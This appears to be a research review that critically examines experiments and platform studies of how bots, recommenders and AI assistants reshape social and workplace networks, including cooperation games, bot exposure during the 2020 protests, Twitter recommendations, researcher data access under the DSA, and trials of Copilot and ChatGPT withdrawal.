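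If human scores were spread evenly from 0 to 4 and everyone chose at random, following the bot in 55% of rounds would create a gap of about 0.33, compared with the observed gap of 0.47. The actual distribution of scores is probably different, so 0.33 is a rough guide, but the scoring rule could explain much of the reported difference.

The people shown in the treatment condition might also have been more accurate from the start. The score uses the answers they gave before seeing the bot's message in that round, so the bot couldn't have corrected those answers directly. But all three statements were on the same topic, and participants may have learned something in one round that helped in the next. Participants in the two conditions were similar in age, gender and party, but differed in education and strength of political identification. A better test would compare the people each participant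 followed with those they saw but didn't follow, leaving the bot out of both groups.

Some homophily appeared independently of the bot. In both conditions, the ties people chose were more assortative by belief than the ties they had been assigned.

The experiment's rules also caused the bot to displace human ties. Each participant had three follows to use, so following the bot meant following one fewer person. If participants followed the bot in 55% of rounds, the human-only network lost about 18% of its follow ties. On a platform with no such limit, people could follow a bot without dropping anyone. Each bot wrote for only one participant, so it had at most one follower and couldn't connect two people.

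### Bots that rearranged human ties

Simple bots without a language model have changed who was connected to whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed such bots in groups of 16 people playing a game for money. In each of 30 rounds, a player could cooperate by paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or defect by paying nothing. After each round, the software picked 5% of the pairs of people at random. One person in each pair, who knew how the other had just played, could then form or break a tie with them.

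In most versions with bots, each person began with one bot as a neighbour. The bots always cooperated, and some also offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a tie with another person. Each version had eight groups.

| Extra offers from bots | Cooperating in first round | Cooperating in last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Form a tie with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
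| Form or break a tie at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Break a tie with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The bots' offers gave 16% of pairs a chance to change their tie in each round, up from 5% without bots. Even when the offers were random, these extra chances were enough to stop the usual decline in cooperation. Measured by the change in cooperation from the first round to the last, random offers account for about 60% of the difference between having no bots and having bots that offered to cut ties with defectors, and the choice of targets accounts for the rest.

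Offering people new ties to cooperators gave defectors more neighbours to exploit. Offering to cut ties with defectors let cooperators gather in clusters, where they gradually came to earn more than defectors. Some defectors also began to cooperate, so the final network reflects both selection and influence.

These groups lost ties at first, but by the last round their density was about the same as in groups without bots. A researcher who measured density only at the start and end would have missed the sorting. Shirado and Christakis warn that bots creating such tightly knit clusters might also encourage groupthink and echo chambers. In this game the people left out were those who refused to contribute, but the same method could separate people by opinion.

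In a second experiment, a single bot with five ties raised cooperation in groups of 16. It dropped its ties to defectors and connected to cooperators. It then offered these cooperators a chance to cut ties with any defecting neighbours or, if they had none, to meet another cooperator. By the later rounds, the bot had moved to the edge of the network. An AI can therefore reorganise a group without becoming central in it, and a test for centrality capture run at the end would have found nothing unusual.

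The bots that offered to cut ties with defectors also worked when participants knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. Labelling an AI account therefore may not remove its effect on the network's structure, at least when accepting its offers is in people's interest.

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis) derives mathematically that an intermediate share of agents promotes cooperation better than a smaller or larger one. The agents in this model influence their neighbours through how they play the game, so the result may not apply to bots that change who is connected to whom.

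### Recommending whom to follow for ideas

AI can also spread attention more evenly. In *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks*, Baten, Bangash and colleagues (2024) asked 420 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a pencil. In each of ten trials, six people recorded their ideas in advance. Two groups of 18 then worked through five rounds. Each person followed two of the six for inspiration and chose again after every round.

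One group in each trial chose unaided. In the other, a system called SocialMuse evaluated all 15 possible pairs for each person and recommended the pair predicted to inspire the most ideas that nobody had submitted before. People with recommendations produced about 0.46 more such ideas per round than the control group, which produced 2.5.

Every source had the same number of followers at the start, so the Gini coefficient of follower counts was 0. In later rounds it averaged 0.32 without recommendations and 0.25 with them. The difference appeared only after more than ten people had chosen in a round.

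In these later rounds, some sources would be more popular than others by chance, so the right baseline for the coefficient is above 0. If 18 people each followed two of the six sources at random, the coefficient would average about 0.17. The control group was 0.15 above this baseline and the recommendation group 0.08, so SocialMuse removed about half of the excess concentration.

It is less clear that this required an AI that predicts creativity. The experiment had no group that received random recommendations, which would also have steered people towards different sources. Such a group would show whether the predictions did anything that random variety could not, and how much people respond simply to being given a recommendation. Baten and colleagues found that participants rated the same idea as slightly more novel, by 0.042 on a five-point scale, when the system had recommended its author.

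The sources had recorded their ideas beforehand, so they couldn't respond to their followers. The followers also never met each other. The experiment can therefore measure how attention was distributed, but not reciprocity or clustering.

### From short sessions to lasting ties

Two of the four experiments compared AI systems with different instructions, and in both the effect on network structure depended heavily on those instructions. In one, the same language model reduced segregation with one set of instructions and pushed groups apart with another. In the other, bots that could make the same number of offers either raised cooperation or let it collapse, depending on their instructions. A finding about one AI system therefore may not apply to another, or even to the same system with different instructions.

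The rules about ties also limited what each experiment could find. Participants in the election and creativity experiments followed a fixed number of accounts, so they could change which accounts they followed but not how many. In the chat experiment, everyone in a room had a tie to everyone else there. Only the cooperation game let people gain and lose individual ties without a fixed total, but the software selected which pairs could change.

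None of the four experiments included a conversational AI account used by many people, like Grok's on X, so they offer little evidence on whether such an account would bridge groups or draw attention away from people.

Ties were also unusually easy to break, because the participants were strangers who knew they would soon part and lost nothing by leaving a group. Someone who leaves a real community may lose friends, useful contacts or a reputation built over years. This makes people slower to leave, so a change in conversational tone that moves strangers between chat rooms may not be enough to end an established tie. But people in real communities exchange messages for months, which gives a small effect much longer to build up.

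The experiments don't show which of these matters more. Discussions in the chat experiment lasted twelve minutes in total, and the odds that a participant would switch groups fell by more than half with each round. The groups were settling down, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the decline of 0.056 per round to weeks of conversation. None of the experiments tested whether the new ties lasted after the AI was removed.

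Huq and colleagues point out that people often can't choose their groups so freely, for example at work or in a family. A softer tone might then affect how much people take part instead of which group they join or leave. Two colleagues who disagree may talk more or less often but stay on the same team, so a study of such a team would have to count messages between members to detect the AI's effect.

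## What do data from social media platforms show?

Researchers can use platform records to follow real communities for months or years, which they could not do in the short experiments with strangers. Li and colleagues used such records to study whether people surrounded by more bots during the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests later had weaker ties among their human contacts than before.

### Bots at the Black Lives Matter protests

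The team collected about 2.5 million tweets about the protests, posted on 7 and 8 June 2020, just after the largest day of street demonstrations. They linked two accounts if one had retweeted or quoted the other, and kept only the core of this network, in which every account had ties to at least two others in the core. The core contained 92,078 accounts. Software labelled 50,982 of them as bots and 27,221 as human, and left the rest unclassified. The team also mapped these accounts' ties on 1–2 May, before George Floyd's death, and on 1–2 September.

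The team then measured how cohesion among humans changed between June and September. For the 3,291 people active in all three periods, they measured local clustering, the share of a person's human contacts who had ties to each other. For communities, they measured the density of ties among human members. They defined a community as a chain of overlapping groups of four accounts. All four accounts in a group had ties to each other, and neighbouring groups shared three members.

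A person's exposure was the number of ties between her contacts and bots. Her own ties to bots didn't count, because people choose whom they retweet and those ties are part of the network being measured. A community's exposure was the number of ties between its humans and its bots, divided by the number possible. With five humans and four bots, 20 such ties are possible, so six ties would give an exposure of 0.3.

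In both analyses, more exposure was associated with a larger loss of cohesion or a smaller gain. The table shows how the coefficient on exposure changes as the regression controls for more factors, with standard errors in brackets. The two columns use different scales, so the sizes of their coefficients aren't comparable.

| What the regression includes | Individuals | Communities |
|---|---|---|
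| 1. Exposure only | −0.282 (0.030) | −0.871 (0.154) |
| 2. Adds starting cohesion | −0.028 (0.017) | −0.894 (0.164) |
| 3. Adds account traits and community size | −0.040 (0.018) | −0.705 (0.184) |
| 4. Adds support for the movement | −0.028 (0.018) | −0.691 (0.183) |
| 5. Lets the association vary with support | 0.154 (0.046) | −0.443 (0.254) |
| Extra association for supporters in model 5 | −0.216 (0.050) | −0.439 (0.311) |

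The community result is fairly steady across the first four models. The individual result is much weaker after the first model, and is statistically significant in the third but not in the second or fourth.

### Were supporters affected more?

Li and her coauthors conclude that the loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement. This conclusion comes from the fifth model, where the coefficient on exposure applies, among individuals, only to people who weren't classed as supporters. For supporters, adding the two figures gives −0.062.

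Among less supportive people, more exposure to bots predicted a rise in clustering. This association was stronger than the negative one among supporters, yet the paper describes it as nearly flat. The paper proposes that bots add noise, which makes communication between humans less rewarding. That would not explain why clustering rose around less supportive people.

The cutoff between supporters and detractors is also unusual. The language model GPT-3.5 scored each person's tweets from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), and people above the median of 0.6 counted as supporters. Someone with a score of 0.5 therefore counted as a "detractor" despite mildly supporting the protests. The scores themselves seem reasonable. In a check on 300 users from a different protest movement, GPT-3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the average rating of two human coders.

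For communities, neither figure in the fifth model is statistically significant. That model splits the overall association into two parts and estimates each less precisely, so the overall association hasn't necessarily disappeared. The fourth model remains the better guide to it. The extra association for supportive communities could plausibly lie anywhere from about −1.05 to 0.17, so the data aren't enough to establish that they lost more than others. Including this extra association raised the share of variation explained only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

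### How many communities were there?

The paper gives three counts of communities: 677 in the main text, 657 in the graph of the raw association, and 642 in the methods and main regressions. The team started with 4,042 communities containing both bots and humans and dropped most of them because they had fewer than three humans. The smaller counts may leave out communities with missing data, but the methods section gives 642 as the number left after the three-human rule alone, so the difference is not fully explained.

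The differences are small, but a bigger concern is that the regressions include 642 communities, although the team could trace only 542 in September. At least 100 must have entered the analysis without a traceable network, presumably with a density of zero. If their members didn't retweet each other on those two days in September, the analysis would count this as the loss of every tie.

### Could the burst of protest explain the decline?

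Nobody assigned bots to people at random, and those exposed to more bots may also have taken part in the protest more intensely.

Communities with greater exposure to bots can lose more human density even when the bots have no effect. For example, two communities might both have a human density of 0.1 in September, with or without bots. In June, members of the first retweeted almost everything, which gave it a human density of 0.6 and a bot exposure of 0.5. Members of the second retweeted less, which gave it a human density of 0.3 and a bot exposure of 0.2. The first community's density therefore falls by 0.5 and the second's by 0.2.

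The community regressions adjust for density in May but not in June, so they can't rule this out. The individual results suggest that it matters. Adjusting for starting clustering shrank the coefficient by 90% and raised the share of variation explained from 2.6% to 68%. The paper describes this starting level as clustering in May. Its close negative relationship with the change in clustering would be easier to understand if it were clustering in June, because the June figure is subtracted to calculate the change.

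The number of contacts could also contribute, because a person with 50 contacts will usually have more ties between contacts and bots than a person with three. The methods section lists the number of contacts as a control, but the regression tables don't include it.

Another useful test would replace the bots with equally active human accounts. If exposure to those accounts predicted the same decline, automation would probably not be the cause.

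The June network contains only posts about the protests, while the September network contains all posts. Li and her coauthors chose this to see whether relationships outlasted the topic. But including all posts gives people more ways to be connected in September, and clustering rose on average for people with no exposure. Some of what the paper calls erosion may therefore be a smaller increase in clustering rather than a decrease.

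To check this, the team repeated the analysis with only protest posts in September. The association with exposure remained statistically significant, at −0.024 for individuals and −1.018 for communities. But the extra association for individual supporters shrank from −0.216 to −0.038, with a standard error of 0.044, so the check doesn't show that the association is concentrated among supporters. The check also covers far fewer people, 714 instead of 3,291, because most had stopped posting about the protests.

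To reduce errors in identifying bots, the team counted an account as a bot only if Botometer, a widely used detection tool, and at least one of the team's own models agreed. Stricter cut-offs barely changed the third model's coefficient for individuals. The coefficient for communities weakened from −0.705 to about −0.41 but remained significant. Stricter cut-offs wouldn't help much, though, if both tools mistook very active protesters for bots. Exposure would then partly measure contact with the most committed people. Twitter had also probably removed some bots before the team collected the data, so the data may undercount them.

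People's networks also overlap, so one lost tie can lower clustering around several people at once. The team found that this affected the individual results and re-estimated them with a model that accounts for the overlap. The coefficient stayed at −0.040, with a standard error of 0.019.

The study gives reasonable evidence that communities with more bot ties at the peak lost more density, but weak evidence that the bots caused the loss. It also provides little information about later agents built on large language models, which hold conversations and could affect human ties quite differently from accounts that mainly amplify posts.

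### A bot that visited everyone

Researchers can learn more about causes when they control the bot. *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that began by accident on aNobii, a social network for book lovers. The researchers had been collecting data through an account called lajello, which had an empty profile. In July 2010, the site began letting members see who had visited their pages, so people noticed that lajello visited about twice a month.

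By the end, 1,263 people had written 2,435 public messages to the account, and 211 had formed a tie to it. In December 2011, only one member, a well-known writer, had received messages from more people. The messages nearly stopped when the researchers paused the visits for about seven months and returned when the visits resumed, which is good evidence that the visits caused them. An account can evidently become central in a network, in the sense that many people write to it, without writing anything itself.

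In November 2011, the bot sent about 3,000 suggestions that one member connect with another. An algorithm that predicted likely ties generated half of the main set, and the rest were random. Of the 361 people who formed any tie in the next 36 hours, 52% followed the bot's suggestion. Aiello and colleagues call this a 52% success rate, but it excludes everyone who formed no tie. About 188 people followed a suggestion, equal to roughly 6% of the number of suggestions sent.

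Some of the ties the algorithm suggested might have formed anyway, but about 11% of the successful suggestions, or around 20 ties, were random pairings that would probably never have formed otherwise. The bot therefore changed who was connected to whom, though only slightly. Its suggestions succeeded more often among people who had already written to the bot, although these people may also have been more sociable.

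Members then argued about the bot and set up one group to defend it (102 members) and another to oppose it (72 members). Among these people, 74% of social ties were within the same group, compared with 52% when the researchers rewired the ties at random. Aiello and colleagues think the dispute exposed a division that already existed. They don't report whether ties between the groups ended afterwards, so the figures don't show that the bot split the community. The site's administrators suspended the bot's account soon after it sent the suggestions, so the researchers couldn't observe longer-term effects.

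### When Twitter began recommending accounts

A sudden change to a platform can substitute for an experiment. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) studied Twitter's July 2010 introduction of "Who to Follow", a feature that recommends accounts. Users formed an average of 7.7 million follow ties a day in the four weeks before the one-week rollout and 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after it. Twitter released no other major product at the time, and the rise persisted after adjustment for growth in the number of users.

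The benefits were uneven. Accounts with up to 10,000 followers gained new followers about 15% faster than before, while those with more than 100,000 gained them about 50% faster. To explain the difference, Su and her coauthors modelled a recommender that takes two random steps along follow ties, from a user to someone she follows and then to someone that person follows. In a network whose ties are otherwise random, the chance that it recommends account $j$ is approximately

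$$P(j) \approx \frac{d_j}{L}$$

where $d_j$ is the account's number of followers and $L$ is the number of ties in the network. Recommendations are therefore roughly proportional to popularity, which on its own should raise every account's followers by the same percentage.

But large accounts were growing more slowly before the recommendation feature arrived. Accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, compared with 0.3% for those with 100 to 1,000. If recommendations added 0.05 percentage points to both rates, the large accounts would grow 50% faster than before and the small ones only 17% faster. Users also accepted recommendations of the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate, according to data from 2015.

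The network's structure changed only modestly. The share of new ties that the other person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%, because popular accounts seldom follow people back. The share that completed at least one triangle rose from 72% to 75%.

An AI account could benefit from the same process. If many people follow it at launch, a recommender of this kind will show it to many more, and the recommender will account for part of its later centrality.

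Su and colleagues measured a short-term effect, and some of the additional ties might have formed later even without recommendations. Long-term effects can even be the opposite of short-term ones. In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), recommending friends of friends could first make the number of ties per person more equal and later much less equal. Some effects persisted after the recommendations stopped, so an AI feature may have changed a network even if the network doesn't recover immediately when the feature is removed.

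Results also depend on what is compared. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) used test accounts on Twitter, some of which followed the platform's recommendations while others relied on social endorsement. The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with denser, more reciprocal and less fragmented networks around them. This doesn't contradict the fall in reciprocity that Su and colleagues found, because they compared new ties across the whole platform before and after a launch.

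### What researchers would need to see

To study an AI agent in this way, researchers need to know when each tie began and ended. Even Su's team, which included a Twitter employee, did not have all these dates, because Twitter stored only the last time one user had followed or unfollowed another. If Anna followed Ben in March, unfollowed him in May and followed him again in July, the record showed only July. The team worked from ties that still existed in August 2011, so it missed any that had formed and ended before then. This omission was acceptable for a study of new ties, but a study of whether an AI agent makes ties lapse would miss many of the ties that ended.

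Researchers also need reliable labels for AI accounts, including undeclared agents run from ordinary accounts. For an AI mediator, the platform would have to record which messages contained text suggested by the AI. Researchers also need to know who had access to the AI and who saw its posts.

Outsiders can sometimes produce part of this information through experiments. In *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025), researchers ran social media accounts and randomised some of the ties around users before following them. Users were 35% more likely to follow a researcher's account back if they already had a tie to another account that followed it. Such an experiment can show why individual ties form, but not how a whole platform changes.

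A platform can also run experiments, because it controls what its users see. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) reports a trial that randomised which accounts Twitter recommended to new users. Among those who accepted all 20 recommendations, the trial significantly changed how similar the accounts they followed were to one another. Those users weren't typical of new members, but the trial shows that a company can randomise a feature and measure the resulting network.

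### Who can obtain the data now

Li and colleagues used a free service that gave academics Twitter's full archive. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X's developer terms also prohibit researchers from republishing full tweets. Li's team can share tweet identifiers and the derived networks, but anyone who wants the original text needs access to X's data service.

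Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal right to some data from designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes. Article 40(12) covers publicly available data, which could include replies and reposts. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data, such as records of what users were shown. A study of deleted ties or of exposure to an AI account's posts would probably need the second route.

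X has been slow to give researchers the access to public data that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. In December 2025, the European Commission fined it €120 million for breaches that included restricting this access. X then agreed to provide the data free to eligible researchers, process applications faster and stop using its terms to forbid them from scraping (collecting data automatically from its pages). The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures.

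The route to non-public data opened in October 2025 and has also been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features. An EU official said in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained access. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied on the first day and waited about 80 working days for a rejection on five of seven counts, including failure to prove its independence from commercial interests. Law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains that the platform can ask for changes even after a regulator approves a request, and that the dispute can go to mediation.

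Applicants must also show that their research concerns a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. Research on the fragmentation of political discussion in Europe might qualify, but a study of an American protest movement would be harder to justify. Britain has no equivalent right in operation. An expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers there still face significant barriers, as Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

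Article 40 of the Digital Services Act may soon help researchers study AI systems that aren't social networks. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Vetted researchers could therefore ask OpenAI for data on how people use ChatGPT.

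## Do private AI assistants replace ties between people or add to them?

OpenAI's records could show what people ask ChatGPT, but not whom they would have asked without it. To find out whether a private assistant replaces human contact, researchers have to compare the contacts of people who have one with those of people who don't.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that private assistants will replace some contact between people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. Someone may ask the assistant a question she would otherwise have asked a friend or colleague. The assistant may also take over a task that would have brought her into contact with other people. For example, an employee who has a chatbot plan a workshop may not meet with her team to plan it.

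The other prediction is that assistants add ties. They may free up time that people spend with each other. They may also make a person more useful to ask, because she can find and explain more. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) calls this second mechanism a "knowledge catalyst".

Both predictions can be true of the same firm, but not of its employees on average. Each question has one person who asks and one who is asked, so if employees ask each other fewer questions on average, they are also asked fewer on average, however knowledgeable the assistant makes them. Some employees can still be asked more if the remaining questions go to fewer people.

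### A customised assistant at a technology firm

Büchsenschuss and her coauthors ran a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some employees received an AI assistant that could draw on the company's own knowledge, and the others worked as usual. After three months, those with the assistant had become significantly more central in the collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks. Specialists, who worked in technical support, gained more centrality in the knowledge-sharing network than generalists, who worked in sales, while generalists had a larger increase in the number of projects they carried out.

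*Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, an account of the experiment in the management journal HCL Review, reports that employees with the assistant gained an average of 7.8 collaboration ties, compared with 1.1 for the others. In the knowledge network they gained 5.2 ties, compared with 0.8. They both approached more colleagues and were approached by more. The account mentions a survey response rate above 95%, so employees probably reported the ties themselves, rather than the researchers taking them from message records.

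These averages also limit how many of the new ties could have been between employees with the assistant and employees without it, because each such tie adds one to both groups' totals. Suppose the two groups were the same size, employees could name only colleagues in the study, and no ties among the employees without the assistant lapsed. Then employees with the assistant formed at most 1.1 of their 7.8 new collaboration ties per person with employees who lacked it, and at least 6.7 with each other.

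This makes it less likely that employees with the assistant gained ties simply because colleagues without it asked them to look things up, an advantage that would disappear once everybody had access. Such requests could account for only about one new tie per person, unless employees without the assistant were also dropping ties to each other.

Training may explain some of the new ties. According to HCL Review, the firm supported the assistant's introduction with training sessions and endorsements from its leaders. If only the employees with the assistant attended the sessions, they may have met each other there. A comparison group trained in some other tool would show how many of the new ties came from the assistant itself.

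The two versions of the working paper also describe the randomisation differently. One says that the researchers assigned 42 teams, while the revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, says that they assigned members of 42 teams. If they assigned whole teams, most close colleagues were in the same condition, but the experiment had only 42 independent units. If they assigned individuals, many users worked alongside non-users, and interference between them could bias the comparison in either direction.

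### Copilot in 66 firms

A much larger trial found little change in how much people interacted with each other. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. The trial ran for six months at each firm, between September 2023 and October 2024, and Microsoft's software logged the workers' activity.

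| Weekly measure | Average before | Effect of access | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.65 | −1.29 | 0.19 |
| Email threads replied to | 13.56 | −0.095 | 0.12 |
| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.22 | +0.081 | 0.046 |

Workers with Copilot spent about 11% less time on email but replied to nearly the same number of conversations. Given the standard error, an average drop of more than about 2.5% in those conversations is unlikely, so Copilot did not noticeably replace email exchanges with colleagues. Workers did not spend the saved time in meetings, which counts against the idea that people use freed time for more contact with colleagues. Regular users gained about four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour.

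Dillon and colleagues warn that the trial was poorly suited to detecting changes that require coordination. The median worker had only one close colleague with access to Copilot. Workers whose colleagues had more access did not respond differently, but even they had access in common with only 37% of their close colleagues on average. If the new ties at the European firm mostly connected users to each other, workers in the Copilot trial had few opportunities to form them.

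The number of threads is also an imperfect measure of the number of ties, because a worker who replies to 14 threads a week could be writing to 14 people or to 3. Microsoft logged how many different people each worker emailed and met one-on-one. Dillon and colleagues used these counts from before the trial to predict who would use Copilot, but their main results don't include Copilot's effect on the counts. Estimating that effect would come closer to showing whether Copilot adds or removes ties than anything in the table.

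Managers may also remove ties between workers. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI performed about as well as teams without it. A company that concluded it needed fewer teams would eliminate ties even if no employee wanted to stop talking to colleagues. Neither the Copilot trial nor the one at the European firm was designed to detect such a reorganisation.

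### Would people still ask a colleague?

The clearest workplace evidence for substitution comes from a study of imagined situations. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave 248 American knowledge workers short scenarios in which they had completed a task with or without AI. The tasks were brainstorming, checking a piece of work, searching for information and seeking reassurance. After each scenario, participants rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback.

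They were less inclined to seek help after working with AI, especially in brainstorming. The difference was smaller when the AI was used in a shared workspace where colleagues could see the exchange. Results did not clearly differ between AI that assisted with the task and AI that did all of it, or between AI with and without access to company documents. The result for document access suggests that customisation alone may not explain why employees at the European firm gained ties.

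The order of the scenarios was not fully random, since everyone began with one that involved no AI. Interest in seeking help declined as participants went on, by a reported 0.009 points per scenario on a five-point scale. The scenarios without AI came about two places earlier on average, so the order would create a gap of only 0.02 points between scenarios with and without AI. Chow and colleagues had planned the study to detect effects of about 0.18.

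A more serious limit is that the scenarios left out most of the ways AI could add ties. Each scenario ended when the task was done, so participants had no saved time to use and no colleagues coming to them with questions. The study can therefore show that AI weakens one reason to approach a colleague, but not whether people end up with fewer ties overall.

### Why the measures can disagree

Intentions, reported ties and logged messages measure different things, and all three can be accurate. Suppose Ines asks Emil, who sits beside her, ten questions a week. Then she gets an assistant that answers most of them. She also learns from it that Greta, in another department, knows about contracts, so she starts emailing Greta once a week.

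| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to colleagues per week | 10 | 3 |
| Colleagues she asks for help | 1 | 2 |
| Questions in the email record per week | 0 | 1 |

If researchers asked Ines about any particular task, she would say she was less likely to turn to a colleague. In a network survey, she would name two people instead of one. Her emails would show only the new contact with Greta, because she talks to Emil in person. Researchers would conclude that the assistant had replaced ties if they counted the questions she asks colleagues, but that it had added ties if they counted the people she talks to.

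Each method also has its own errors. People don't always do what they intend, particularly when a deadline is close or a colleague is busy. Reported ties depend on memory and on what each person counts as collaboration. Employees at the European firm also knew whether they had the new assistant, and enthusiasm for it could have led them to name more colleagues. Logs avoid this problem but miss conversations in corridors, and researchers can't tell a request for help from a calendar reminder unless they examine the content.

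De Stefano and Oseguera (2026), in *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, planned a registered trial that should measure behaviour rather than intentions. They planned to hire 330 freelancers for a real task between July and November 2026 and log every consultation with teammates and a supervisor, including when people ask for help, how often and what about. The main comparison is between 55 pairs with AI and 55 without, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Because the researchers choose the pairs, the trial can show whether teammates talk less, but not whether workers would find new people to talk to.

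### How company records can reveal bridges and silos

Researchers studying remote work have developed ways to measure whether ties connect different parts of a company, which counts of messages or contacts don't show. *Large-Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (Yu, Lindley and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of Microsoft by Yang and colleagues (2021), which found that collaboration became more static and more siloed when the whole company moved to remote work. Yu, Lindley and colleagues followed 11,083 people who joined Microsoft in early 2022 and compared them with longer-serving employees in similar jobs.

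For each of 24 weeks, Yu and colleagues mapped every person's one-on-one contacts, with separate maps for meetings, email and instant messages. The strength of a tie between $i$ and $j$ was

$$w_{ij} = \sqrt{w_{i \to j} \times w_{j \to i}}$$

where $w_{i \to j}$ is the number of messages from $i$ to $j$ that week. If Ines sends Greta nine emails and gets four back, the strength is 6. If Greta never replies, it is 0 and the tie doesn't count, so a mass mailing can't make its sender look well connected.

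They then calculated three figures for each person: the number of contacts, the total strength of those ties, and the number of separate groups her contacts would form if she were removed, which measures bridging. In the office of eight, Carla's contacts at first form two groups, one of which is just Emil. After she replaces him with the AI account, her human contacts form one group.

Researchers could calculate the same figures in a trial that randomly assigns an assistant to some departments. If employees with the assistant gained five contacts each but their contacts still formed the same number of groups, the assistant would have made departments more tightly knit without connecting them. The gains at the European firm could be of this kind, since a count of ties doesn't show where in the company they lead. Weekly records would also show whether people lose old ties before they gain new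 ones, which a survey before and after can't.

Companies can also design software to create bridges. Yu and colleagues examined a feature in Microsoft's knowledge base that suggests colleagues with expertise in a topic, and they think it could help new employees expand their networks. New employees chose whether to use it, so those who did may have been keener to meet people. Still, an assistant that replies "ask Greta" will probably affect a network differently from one that gives Greta's answer without mentioning her, and a trial could randomise which one employees get.

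### Taking the assistant away

Outside work, the strongest evidence comes from a trial in which existing users gave up AI assistants. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants.

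People who went without AI for two weeks reported more in-person interaction than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations. In daily surveys they also reported more social interactions (0.15 standard deviations), and this difference widened over the two weeks. They felt slightly less lonely, and their working hours did not detectably change. The increase in social contact counts against the idea that assistants mainly free up time for other people, since losing them would then have reduced contact.

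The participants' explanations suggest that unanswered questions were only part of the reason. They were asked how their social lives had changed, and one person could mention several things. In the two-week group, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, 9.2% credited more free time or fewer distractions from using their devices less, and 42.3% reported little or no change. Some of the effect might have appeared if people had given up any absorbing app. A comparison group that gave up a different online service would separate this from the effect of losing an assistant.

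Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own contacts. Someone paid to give up AI may expect to become more sociable and notice conversations she would otherwise have forgotten. The lower loneliness seemed to last two weeks after the trial, but 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, against 66% of the one-day group, so the respondents in the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

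Even with these limits, the trial is better evidence of substitution than the vignettes, because people had to manage without AI in their actual lives. It doesn't show whether they made new acquaintances or saw more of people they already knew, since it didn't map their networks. It also doesn't show that adopting an assistant reduces contact by the same amount, because people who lose a tool they have built habits around may need more help for a while than people who never had it.

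### Does talking to a chatbot crowd out talking to people?

In an earlier study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

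People who spent more time with the chatbot socialised less with other people by the end of the study, after adjustment for how much they had socialised at the start. Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, so other factors could explain this link. For example, a person whose friends were away that month might both socialise less and chat more. The features that researchers randomised had no clear average effect on socialising. Socialising also fell slightly across all the groups, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that the season or holidays could explain the fall.

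People's preferences changed more clearly than their behaviour. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report that daily conversations in a 981-person study with OpenAI shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. In two shorter experiments, they asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally wanted a human. This could weaken ties over time, though people who are happy to confide in a chatbot may also keep confiding in their friends.

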